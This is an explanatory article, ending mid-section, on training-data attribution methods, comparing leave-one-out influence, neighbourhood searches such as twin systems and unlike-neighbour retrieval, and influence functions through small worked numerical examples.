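# Tracing predictions to training data through neighbourhoods of the decision boundary

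## How a training example can affect a prediction

Training-data attribution scores the examples a machine-learning model learned from by how responsible each one is for a particular output. Suppose a model that sorts animal photographs labels a new picture "wolf". An attribution method uses the picture, the model and the training set to give every training photograph a score, which is high if the photograph led to the label and low or negative otherwise. Engineers use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned training data, debug strange behaviour and choose data for the next model. The idea is older than modern neural networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace its simplest form to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who wrote in 1982 about "case deletion diagnostics", which involve removing one case from the data, refitting the model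 and seeing what changes.

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and methods differ in which meaning they adopt. quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a documentation page for a software library, lists methods that estimate the effect of removing a data point and retraining, methods that track how much each point reduced the model's error during training, methods that build a simpler surrogate model, and methods that find training samples the model treats as similar to the new input. Methods of the last kind are appealing because they explain a prediction by showing which training examples are near the input. However, these neighbours are not always the examples responsible for the prediction, even in a model small enough to work out by hand.

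### Scores, boundaries and representations

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. With two classes, positive and negative, it typically computes a number, called the score, whose sign determines the class. R4DS's *Maximal Margin Classifier*, a set of study notes on a statistics textbook, describes the linear version, in which the score is a constant plus the sum of the input's features, each multiplied by a weight. The decision boundary consists of the inputs with a score of exactly zero, which favours neither class. The boundary can be a single point if the inputs are points on a line, while for photographs it is a surface in a space with as many dimensions as there are pixel values.

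Margin here means the signed score of an input, used to measure how far the input lies from the decision boundary. R4DS and many textbooks use the word only for the distance between the boundary and the closest training point. A score and a distance usually rise and fall together, but one of the removals below moves them in opposite directions.

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters (its weights and constants) to reduce the loss, a number that grows as predictions on the training examples get worse. A neural network has many parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer turns the output of the layer below into a new list of numbers, called that layer's representation of the input. In most network classifiers the final step is linear, as in the textbook case, but its weights apply to the last representation instead of the raw pixels. Two inputs with almost identical final representations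 therefore get almost identical scores, even if a person would see nothing in common between them. This is a main reason for looking at neighbours.

### Four points on a line

Take a training set of four points. A sits at +1 and B at +3, both in the positive class. C sits at −1 and D at −3, both in the negative class. The classifier puts its threshold midway between the innermost positive point and the innermost negative point, and scales its score to equal +1 at the one and −1 at the other. If $p$ is the position of the innermost positive point and $n$ that of the innermost negative point, the score of an input $x$ is

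$$f(x) = \frac{x - (p+n)/2}{(p-n)/2}.$$

With all four points in place, $p = 1$ and $n = -1$, the threshold is 0, and the formula reduces to $f(x) = x$.

This is the one-dimensional case of a standard method, the maximum-margin classifier. Cortes and Vapnik observed in *Support Vector Networks* that building such a boundary takes only a small part of the training data, the points they called support vectors. In the example, these are A and C.

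A test point at 2.5 has a score of 2.5, well above the threshold. Deleting B and refitting the classifier doesn't change this score, because A and C are still the innermost points and the threshold stays at 0. Yet anyone asked to justify the prediction with a training example would choose B, because it is in the same class and only half a unit away, while A is three times as far.

Deleting A, by contrast, makes B the innermost positive point, moves the threshold to 1, and lowers the score at 2.5 to 0.75. The table shows all four removals and includes a second test point at 0.5.

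| Training set | Threshold | Score function | Score at 2.5 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four points | 0 | $x$ | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Without A | 1 | $(x-1)/2$ | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Without B | 0 | $x$ | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Without C | −1 | $(x+1)/2$ | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Without D | 0 | $x$ | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Removing A flips the prediction at 0.5 from positive to negative. A is also the training point nearest to 0.5, so a search for neighbours would have found the right example. But the same search fails at 2.5, and nothing in the search distinguishes the two cases.

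### Leave-one-out influence

The table is a list of leave-one-out influences. The leave-one-out influence of a training example is the change in a prediction when one removes that example and retrains the model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z_k) = m(\theta^*(D)) - m(\theta^*(D \setminus z_k)),$$

where $D$ is the training set, $z_k$ the example in question, $\theta^*(\cdot)$ the parameters that training produces from a given set, and $m$ whatever one chooses to measure about the trained model. If $m$ is the score at 2.5, then A has an influence of 1.75, C of 0.75, and B and D of exactly zero.

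The choice of $m$ matters. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the loss on the test input and reverse the subtraction, so that a positive number still marks an example that helped. They call examples with positive influence proponents and those with negative influence opponents. The same training example can support one prediction and count against another in the same class. Measured by the score, C is a proponent of the positive prediction at 2.5, because removing it lowers the score, and an opponent of the positive prediction at 0.5, because removing it raises the score.

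C's effect on the test point at 2.5 is also odd. Removing C moves the threshold to −1, which puts the test point 3.5 units from the boundary instead of 2.5, yet its score falls from 2.5 to 1.75. The score falls because the gap between the innermost points doubles from 2 units to 4, which halves the score per unit of distance. C therefore weakens the prediction when its effect is measured by distance, but strengthens it when measured by score.

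B has zero influence at every test point on the line, even one at +3 that is an exact copy of B, because A alone is enough to fix the positive side of the boundary. B would matter a great deal if A were gone, but removing examples one at a time can't detect this group effect. Influence depends on the rest of the training set and on the rule that turns the set into a model, as well as on how close two inputs are.

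The exact zeros come from this particular fitting rule, and whether influential examples sit near the boundary depends on the rule as well as the data. Moving D from −3 to −300 would not change this classifier. Ordinary least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising the average squared error, behaves in almost the reverse way. Hammoudeh and Lowd show a set of points along the line $y = 2x$ with a single outlier at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$. That outlier shifts the fitted line so far that it predicts the whole training set badly, and in general there is no limit to how far one outlier can shift a least-squares fit.

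### Why nobody simply retrains

Leave-one-out influence has a clear meaning, applies to any kind of model and requires no assumptions about how the model works internally. But it can take a lot of computation, because measuring it for all $n$ training examples requires training the model $n + 1$ times, once on the full set and once with each example left out. The four points require five fits, which take a minute by hand.

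Retraining a language model once for every training document is impractical. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a model family whose data and code are public. The family's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. The text mix for the main training stage contained 3.87 billion documents. One retraining per document would occupy the same cluster for roughly 590 million years and cost more than $10 quadrillion. Olmo is a modest model, and others take far more computation to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, close to 180 times the processor time of the Olmo run, and cost $490 million.

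Although the number of retrainings stays the same, they can run in parallel because none depends on another, and the resulting models can be stored so that each new test input needs only a new prediction from each model.

Randomness in training makes an example's influence harder to measure. Training a neural network starts from random parameters and feeds in the data in random order, so two runs on the same data generally produce different models. If the score at a test input changes after an example is removed, part of the change may be due to this randomness. Averaging over many training runs reduces the noise, but according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's influence to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models or more. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the average isn't the only thing worth knowing. In a small regression problem,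 they found a training point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions across runs. An attribution method that measures only average shifts would rank that point low.

Researchers still retrain models on a small scale to check methods that need less computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports one of the more careful attempts, using GPT2-small, a language model tiny by present standards, and a training set of 1,024 text sequences. The experimenters picked 50 sequences at random before computing any attribution scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences. They kept the starting parameters and data order the same within a seed so that any difference would come from the missing sequence. Measuring the influence of 50 examples this way took 2,550 training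 runs. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a test on larger models, up to the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, again with 50 randomly chosen sequences. The researchers replayed a recorded course of training with one sequence left out and measured the change in loss on 64 other sequences. This kind of replay is narrower in scope because it measures a sequence's effect on one particular run rather than on training in general.

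Choosing the examples for these checks at random stops anyone from testing a method only on the examples it ranks highest. But a sample of 50 may well contain none of the few examples that matter most to a given prediction. The true leave-one-out influence is therefore unknown for nearly all the training data of nearly all large models. People rely instead on estimates of it, such as influence functions, which use derivatives of the loss, or on measures of something different that they hope will track it.

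### Three questions about one prediction

It helps to ask what a method would be measuring if it worked perfectly. A list of training examples attached to a prediction may answer any of these:

1. Which training examples resemble this input?
2. Which training examples does the model treat like this input?
3. Which training examples would change the prediction if one removed them and retrained?

Resemblance can be measured without access to the model, by counting shared words or comparing texts with separate software. Finding examples that the model treats alike requires access to its internals, usually its representations. In the four-point example, both searches return B for the test point at 2.5 because each input is the same number as its representation. The searches can return different results if the points are photographs and their positions are numbers that a network computes from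 them. The test photograph might share a snowy background with the photograph at −3 and have no visible likeness to B, at 3. A search for resemblance could then return the photograph at −3, while a search by representation would still return B. Removal picks out A in both versions of the example.

The term "training data attribution" is currently used for both similarity and causal influence, so a reader can learn very little from the term alone about what a method's scores mean. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use it to describe how their language model, Steerling-8B, can accompany its output with the training texts whose representations are most similar. Under the heading "Similarity not causation", they say that they make no claim about training influence, since such a claim would require approximating what retraining would do.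 *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the same term for finding causal influence rather than overlap in wording.

There is some evidence that the difference also matters in practice, beyond the four-point example. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026), the training examples estimated to help most on a test input were not necessarily the most similar to it in wording. The suggested explanation is that a model can also improve on an input by training on a contrasting example, much as C, from the opposite class, raises the score at 2.5. However, the comparison used gradients to estimate influence, so it doesn't establish what retraining would have shown.

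In a broader comparison, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) ran 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. They grouped the methods by their source of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, or word overlap. Methods from the same group agreed moderately well in how they scored the training data. Methods from different groups agreed little, and their level of agreement varied by task, but the pattern was consistent across models. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the groups capture distinct notions of influence. Methods that measure different things would disagree in this way, but so would several poor estimates of a single quantity. Comparing the methods with one another, without retraining, can't fully separate the two explanations.

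## What a neighbourhood in decision space can mean

Some attribution methods are meant to show both how a model treats an input and which training examples led to its prediction, by looking at the training examples around the input in the model's "decision space". *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to trace a language model's output to its origins, calls this family "neighbor space retrieval" and distinguishes it from ordinary similarity search. The phrase has no standard definition. At least five things could count as a neighbourhood, and they can return different training examples for the same test input.

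### What the survey claims

The description in the survey amounts to four claims:

1. The method finds training examples that matter to the model's decision in the way the test input does.
2. It estimates how the prediction would shift if someone removed or altered particular training examples.
3. It captures non-linear relationships that simple vector spaces miss.
4. It is costly for large models and datasets, because it processes one subset of the data after another.

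The work by Fotouhi and colleagues cited for this description uses an in-context method. It puts text into a language model's prompt and estimates how much whole datasets contributed to the output. Pang and colleagues also mention systems that look up stored text while a language model generates its output. The description doesn't correspond to a single algorithm, so each claim has to be checked against methods that might fit it.

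The claim about examples that matter "as the test input does" is hard to take literally, because the model never trained on the test input and so was not shaped by it. The claim may mean that the model treats these examples and the test input alike. It may also mean that the test input would have changed the model in a similar way if it had been in the training set. In that case, the method would compare gradients rather than search for neighbours in the usual sense.

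The claim about removal is separate, since B on the four-point line has no influence even on an exact copy of itself. The computational burden the survey describes also comes from removal. Removing subset after subset requires processing the data repeatedly, while finding neighbours takes one pass through the training set and then a search. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, report preparing 60,000 images for such a search in under two hours on a laptop. Each new image then took less than 30 seconds to prepare and a twentieth of a second to look up.

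The contrast with "simple vector spaces" over non-linear relationships holds only if the vectors come from outside the model, and often they don't. Pang and colleagues note that similarity search commonly uses the model's own internal representations, and by the time an input reaches a late layer, the network has applied most of its non-linear steps. They also say that gradient-based methods capture non-linear dependencies, so this property can't be what defines the family.

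### Five kinds of nearness

Suppose a network's last layer before the output has $n$ units, with activations $h_1(x), \dots, h_n(x)$ for an input $x$, and computes the score

$$s(x) = w_1 h_1(x) + \dots + w_n h_n(x) + b.$$

**Nearness in activations** is measured directly between two lists of activations, usually by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each unit. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that use real training examples, traces this rule to Caruana and colleagues. Their 1999 system explained a network's predictions of death from pneumonia by finding the earlier patients whose hidden-layer activations were closest to the new patient's. Other researchers compare the directions of the two lists instead of the distance between them, or search several layers.

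**Nearness in feature contributions** is measured after multiplying each activation by its output weight. The contribution of unit $i$ is $c_i(x) = w_i h_i(x)$, so a unit with zero weight doesn't affect the distance between two inputs. In a network with several classes, each class has its own weights, and the usual choice is the weights of the predicted class.

**Nearness in outputs** depends only on the final score, or on the list of scores if there are several classes. Measuring it requires no access to the network's internals, but it ignores how the network computed those scores.

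**Membership of the same linear region** applies to networks whose units pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, the score of such a network is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The weights change only where some unit switches on or off. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one on/off pattern. A network with a single input and two such units is enough to show the idea:

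$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-2) - 0.5.$$

Between 0 and 2 the score is $x - 0.5$, which rises with the input, and above 2 it is $3.5 - x$, which falls. The inputs 1.9 and 2.1 both score 1.4, but a small increase strengthens the positive prediction at 1.9 and weakens it at 2.1, because the two lie in different regions. The inputs 0.4 and 1.9 share a region but belong to different classes, since the score crosses zero at 0.5. Region membership therefore identifies the rule the network applies to an input, but not which side of the boundary the input falls on. Membership is also binary, and a large network has so many possible patterns of unit states that a test input may share its exact pattern with no training example. Counting the units whose states differ between two inputs would give a distance instead.

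**Nearest unlike neighbours** are the closest training examples on the other side of the decision boundary. This rule selects examples but doesn't specify how to measure distance, which can be between raw inputs, activations or contributions. Poché and colleagues determine a training example's side by the model's prediction for it, whereas older work uses its recorded class. The two definitions differ when the model misclassifies a training example.

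Pang and colleagues classify neighbour space retrieval as a black-box method, which means it works without access to a model's internals. That classification fits when nearness is measured in the model's outputs. It also fits unlike neighbours if distance is measured between raw inputs. The other kinds of neighbourhood require the model's activations, its weights or both.

### One test input, two candidates

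For example, a classifier's last layer might have three units, with weights (1, 1, 0.1) towards the positive class and no bias term. A test input produces the activations (2, 0, 1). The two candidate training examples are P, with activations (2, 0, 5), and Q, with activations (1, 1, 1).

| | Test input | P | Q | Nearer to the test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 1) | Q (1.41 against 4) |
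| Contributions | (2, 0, 0.1) | (2, 0, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.1) | P (0.4 against 1.41) |
| Score | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Q (0 against 0.4) |
| Units switched on | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | P |

Comparing activations or outputs selects Q, while comparing contributions selects P. If these three units are the network's only hidden layer and have the on/off form described above, only P shares a linear region with the test input. Both candidates have positive scores, so neither can serve as an unlike neighbour.

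P shows what the prediction rests on better than Q does. Unit 1 contributes 2 of the test input's score of 2.1, and it also contributes 2 to P's score. Q has the same total score as the test input, but units 1 and 2 contribute 1 each. Suppose the label is "wolf", unit 1 responds to the muzzle and unit 2 responds to the ears. The network then classifies both the test photograph and P as wolves because of the muzzle, and Q as a wolf because of the muzzle and the ears together. Switching off unit 1 would cut the test input's score to 0.1 and P's to 0.5, but leave Q with 1.1. Q is the better example only for finding an input about which the model is equally confident.

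Another reason to distrust plain activations is that they depend on how each unit is scaled, which can change without affecting any prediction. For example, we can scale down the weights feeding into the third unit so that its activations are divided by ten, then multiply its outgoing weight by ten. Every input keeps the same score, but the activations of the test input, P and Q become (2, 0, 0.1), (2, 0, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.1), so a search by activations now returns P instead of Q. Contributions are the same under both scalings.

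However, contributions to the predicted class don't show how close an input is to getting a different label. If a rival class has weights (0, 0, 0.4), the test input and Q each beat it by 1.7, scoring 2.1 against 0.4. P's large third activation gives the rival a score of 2, so P beats it by only 0.5. The third unit has little effect on the contributions to the predicted class, so they don't reflect this smaller margin. Contributions to the gap between the two scores do reflect it. With them, P's distance from the test input grows from 0.4 to 1.2, which is still slightly less than Q's.

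None of this determines whether removing P or Q would change the prediction. P could be as redundant as B was on the line. All five kinds of nearness start from a trained model and leave out the rule that produced it.

### Twin systems

Kenny and Keane turned the comparison of contributions into a general procedure. They come from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that handles a new problem by looking up similar past ones. A twin system pairs a neural network with a case-based system that uses the same training data. The network makes the predictions, and its twin supplies examples to explain them. For a classifier the steps are:

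1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Run every training example through it and record which class it predicts.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to that class's output, and store the resulting list.
4. Do the same for the test input.
5. Find the training examples whose lists are nearest, and show them in their original form, as images or rows of a table.

The features are the raw inputs for tabular data and the activations of a late layer for images, since a single pixel means little on its own.

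If only one layer of weights separates the features from the output, step 3 is the multiplication used for P and Q. Otherwise a feature's effective weight depends on the input, and the contributions have to be estimated. Kenny and Keane tried three estimators that pass the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer. One of them, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input.

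The choice of estimator can greatly change how far apart two inputs are. In the one-input network above, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives the inputs 1.9 and 2.1 the same contribution, 1.9, because both scores exceed the score at zero by that amount. A simpler estimator multiplies each input by the slope of the score, which gives 1.9 and −2.1. The two inputs, which are 0.2 apart and have identical scores, are therefore in the same place under DeepLIFT and 4 apart under the simpler estimator. Poché and colleagues say that Kenny and Keane adopted the simpler estimator in later work for some networks. Poché and colleagues also point to general doubts about whether such estimators reflect a network's inner workings, and those doubts extend to any neighbours found through them.

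Keane and Kenny (2019) screened 1,102 search results and read 90 papers in full for their survey, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. They found 34 papers on true twin systems, describing 21 distinct systems, the earliest from 1999. At first, a South Korean group gave each input feature one weight for the whole dataset. In one version, the weight was the average change in the network's predictions after setting that feature to zero. A single set of weights can't represent a feature that matters for some inputs and not for others, which is common in non-linear models.

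Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, weighted features separately for each test input. Their example was a network that predicts blood alcohol, which rises and then falls after someone stops drinking, so the effect of time reverses. Their system makes altered copies of the test input, changing one feature at a time, and gets the network's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The sizes of the model's coefficients set the feature weights for a nearest-neighbour search of the training data.

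This is close to using linear regions. If the altered copies all stay inside one region of a piecewise-linear network, the fitted coefficients are that region's weights. But the search applies the test input's weights to every training example, even those in regions where the network computes a different linear function. Kenny and Keane avoid this by calculating each training example's contributions separately.

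A person looking at the retrieved examples may not see what they have in common. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may attribute the match to colour when the model was using shape. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, similarly warn that a user may not see why a retrieved case is relevant. Kenny and Keane therefore add a map of the image area that corresponds to the most important feature. For a handwritten 4 whose nearest unlike neighbour was a 9, the map highlighted the gap at the top of the 4, which a stroke closes in the 9.

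### How often the neighbours agree with the network

A twin ought at least to reach the same decisions as its network. Kenny and Keane measured this by letting the retrieved examples predict a class for each test input, then counting how often that class matched the network's prediction. In the first experiment they used seven tabular datasets and small networks with one hidden layer. The second had five tests on three image datasets, with larger networks. These are the average agreement rates, where 1 means that the twin and the network never differed:

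| What the search compares | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, all counted equally | 0.911 | not tested |
| Inputs with one set of weights for the dataset (two methods) | 0.944 and 0.949 | not tested |
| Inputs weighted by a local linear model | 0.933 | not tested |
| Activations | not tested | 0.849 |
| Contributions, estimated with DeepLIFT | 0.990 | 0.996 |

Contributions did better than activations in both experiments. The gap was widest in the hardest image test (0.984 for contributions, 0.705 for activations), which used features from a large network trained on other pictures. The two were almost level on handwritten digits. Weighting features separately for each test input, as Nugent and Cunningham do, did slightly worse here than using the same weights for every input, so local weighting isn't enough by itself.

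The set-up somewhat favoured weighted searches. Kenny and Keane picked datasets on which an unweighted search did poorly, and removed every training example that the network misclassified. With those examples left in, agreement fell but the ranking of the methods barely changed.

A bigger problem is that the comparison favoured the contributions over the activations. Step 3 uses each example's contributions to the class the network predicts for it, so the prediction helps decide which examples count as near. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a strength that the neighbours tend to share the test input's predicted class. That may well be a strength when choosing examples to show people, but it makes high agreement less impressive. Once the misclassified examples are removed, picking a training example at random from the network's predicted class would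 score a perfect 1.

Four of the tabular datasets had only two classes, and their networks had a single output, so this problem doesn't arise there. On those four, agreement averaged 0.947 for raw inputs and 0.983 for contributions. On the three datasets with more classes, it rose from 0.863 for raw inputs to 1 for contributions. Contributions seem to carry something that raw inputs lack, but the gain is smaller on the two-class datasets, where this problem doesn't affect the test.

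The choice of layer may also have put the activations at a disadvantage in the image experiment. In four of the five tests, they came from the first of three fully connected layers, so two more layers still had to process them before the network produced its output. Caruana's rule might have matched the network more often if applied to the last hidden layer.

Even a fair comparison of agreement rates would not show whether the neighbours explain anything. A search by output score, the rule that picked Q, would achieve almost perfect agreement because two inputs with nearly equal scores almost always fall on the same side of the boundary. Nearest unlike neighbours would have an agreement rate of zero by definition, however much they revealed about the boundary.

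In one example, the network misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the twin retrieved three training images labelled 0 that look rather like a 6. These images may have led to the error, but the twin doesn't test this, which would require removing them and retraining the network.

### Cases between the input and the boundary

The nearest example in the same class may be closer to the decision boundary than the test input, or further from it. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued in *Explanation oriented retrieval* that an example between the test input and the boundary makes a more convincing explanation than the nearest neighbour. This is an *a fortiori* ("all the more so") argument. If a driver doubts that they are over the alcohol limit, it helps to point to someone of the same build who drank less and was still over the limit.

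Their method relied on expert knowledge of which direction counts as more marginal. For each feature and each class, someone had to draw a curve showing how an example's usefulness changes as its value moves away from the test input's. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) reports that an expert preferred the more marginal case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the other, the nearest neighbour was identical to the test case.

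Cummins and Bridge dropped the curves. The simplest version of their method finds the nearest unlike neighbour, then returns the example from the test input's own class that is most similar to that neighbour. On the four-point line, the nearest unlike neighbour of the test point at 2.5 is C, at −1, so the method returns A, the positive example closest to C. Every ordinary neighbour search returns B instead. The two examples the method picks out, A and C, are also the only ones whose removal changed the score. That match depends on the maximum-margin rule, but it gives some reason to look towards the boundary for influential examples.

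The shortcut can return an example that isn't between the test point and the boundary. For the test point at 0.5, it again returns C and then A, although A, at +1, is further from the boundary than the test point. No training example lies in between. Cummins and Bridge devised a stricter version in which the chosen example must be more similar to the test input than the unlike neighbour is. A passes that check too, at a distance of 0.5 against C's 1.5, so the check doesn't ensure that the example is in between. With 85 stored cases, the stricter version also found no suitable example for 41% of test cases, compared with 20% for the simple version.

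An unlike neighbour can also mislead when the classifier takes a vote among several nearby examples. A stray example of the other class may be right beside the test input but outvoted, so that both fall on the same side of the boundary. Cummins and Bridge therefore look for an unlike neighbour that is further from the nearest same-class example than the test input is, to make it more likely that the boundary lies between the test input and the unlike neighbour.

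They tried their methods on records of 127 people whom researchers had breathalysed in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005. Thirty staff and students of their department saw pairs of explanations for correct predictions and chose the more convincing one. The simple version beat the hand-drawn curves 27 to 2, with one tie. Sixteen had heard about the idea of marginal cases beforehand, but the other fourteen gave much the same answers.

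The experiment measured how persuasive a case was, which can differ greatly from how much the case contributed to the prediction. The classifier made each prediction by a vote among the three most similar people on record. The person presented as the explanation might not have been one of those three, in which case deleting their record would have left the vote unchanged. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that their explanations use different cases from the ones behind the classification, and consider this only a small loss of fidelity. That may be fair when the aim is to convince a driver, but for training-data attribution it means that an *a fortiori* case might have no influence on the prediction it explains.

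### Looking across the boundary

A test input's nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training example from another class, gives a rough idea of where the boundary is. If the score varies continuously, it must reach zero on the straight line between an input with a positive score and one with a negative score. But Poché and colleagues note that it may reach zero more than once along that line. The nearest stretch of boundary may also lie in another direction, where there are no training examples. When data are sparse, as is normal for images, the nearest unlike neighbour can be far from the test input and differ from it in many respects at once.

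Much of the recent work handles the shortage by constructing examples. Keane and colleagues describe a system for time series, such as heartbeat recordings, that starts with the nearest unlike neighbour from the training data. It then uses the stretches of the recording that most affect the network's prediction to construct a new recording, close to the original but with a different predicted class. The new recording shows what would have changed the output, but it can't be used to answer a question about training data, because the network never trained on it.

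Real examples near the boundary are also more likely to contain errors. Cummins and Bridge warn that cases with wrong values or labels tend to sit at the edges of their class, which is where their method searches. This is a drawback when the aim is to reassure a user, but useful to an engineer looking for mislabelled data. Whether the search finds such examples depends on how "unlike" is defined. Suppose a photograph of a wolf is labelled "dog", but the network classifies it as a wolf. A search by recorded class can return it as an unlike neighbour of another wolf photograph, while a search by the network's predictions will miss it.

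## Gradient-based influence estimates compared with similarity

The searches described so far rely on where a finished model places its training examples. Most do not use the examples' labels, and none accounts for how well the model fits each example. Gradient-based attribution uses both. The gradient of an example's loss, which is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to the model's parameters, gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on those parameters. A few further steps turn the gradient into an estimate of leave-one-out influence without retraining.

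### From extra weight to removal

The influence function is an old tool from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to modern machine learning. The derivation starts by giving one training example slightly more weight. Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ examples. With an extra weight $\epsilon$ on the example $z$, training would instead find

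$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The parameters shift only a little in directions where it curves steeply, because a larger shift would raise the loss on the rest of the training set.

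Every example already has a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The chain rule carries the change in parameters over to any measure $m$ of the trained model:

$$m(\hat\theta) - m(\hat\theta_{-z}) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The left side is the leave-one-out influence. The right side uses only the model that already exists.

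The estimate treats a whole example as an infinitesimal change. It also assumes that training reached a minimum and that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and their Hessian may then have no usable inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual fix, which replaces the Hessian with an approximation that never curves downwards and adds a small constant to its diagonal.

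### Residual, curvature and similarity

Koh and Liang worked the formula out for logistic regression, which turns a linear score $\theta^\top x$ into a probability with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y\theta^\top x})$. Taking the score of the test input as the measure $m$, the influence of a training example becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\; y\,\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x.$$

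Koh and Liang measured the loss on the test input instead, which only multiplies every training example's influence by a common factor.

The term $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$ is the size of the residual, which equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model fits an example almost perfectly, the residual is close to zero and so is the influence, however similar the example is to the test input. This is one reason to expect influential examples near the decision boundary. Outliers and mislabelled examples have large residuals and can dominate.

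The remaining term, $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$, is a similarity adjusted for curvature. Without $H^{-1}$ it would be the ordinary dot product of the two inputs, which ranks examples exactly as a nearest-neighbour search does if all the inputs have the same length. The adjustment can reverse its sign. Take images with two pixels that are usually bright together, so that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

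The test image is (4, 1) and a training image with the same label is (1, 4). Their dot product is 8, but their adjusted similarity is −1/3, so the training image counts against the test image's label. Fitting (1, 4) better raises the weight on the second pixel. Raising only that weight would disturb the scores of all the other images, in which both pixels are bright, so training also lowers the weight on the first pixel. The test image's score depends mainly on the first pixel, so it falls.

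Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with and without curvature for a classifier that separated handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the curvature, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be either. When they included it, many of the harmful images were themselves 7s. A plain nearest-neighbour search misses these images because it cannot mark a similar example with the right label as harmful.

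### The four points again

Points B and D had no effect on the maximum-margin classifier. A logistic model with the score $wx$ and no constant depends on all four points. Since a threshold at zero separates the classes, a larger $w$ always reduces the loss, and training would increase $w$ forever. Adding a penalty of $(\lambda/2)w^2$ to the average loss prevents this. With $\lambda$ at about 0.206, the best $w$ is 1, so the score of each input is again $x$.

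A and C have residuals of size $1/(1+e) = 0.2689$, and B and D have residuals of size $1/(1+e^3) = 0.0474$. The second derivative of the average loss, including the penalty, is 0.5072. The estimated influences on the score at 2.5 are therefore

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.2689 \times 1 \times 2.5}{4 \times 0.5072} = 0.33, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.0474 \times 3 \times 2.5}{4 \times 0.5072} = 0.18.$$

The table compares these with exact refits, which leave the penalty and the weights of the other three points as they were.

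| Training point | Distance from 2.5 | Estimated influence | Influence after refitting | Influence under the maximum-margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (+1) | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 1.75 |
| B (+3) | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C (−1) | 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| D (−3) | 5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0 |

B is the nearest point and has about half the influence of A. Its residual is less than a fifth of A's, but it lies further out and so has three times the leverage on $w$, which makes up part of the difference. C has as much influence as A despite being in the other class and more than twice as far away, because a negative example at −1 has exactly the same effect on $w$ as a positive example at +1. For the same reason, D has the same influence as B, although it is the most distant point. The influence function ranks the points correctly here but underestimates B's influence by about a sixth.

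### Following the course of training

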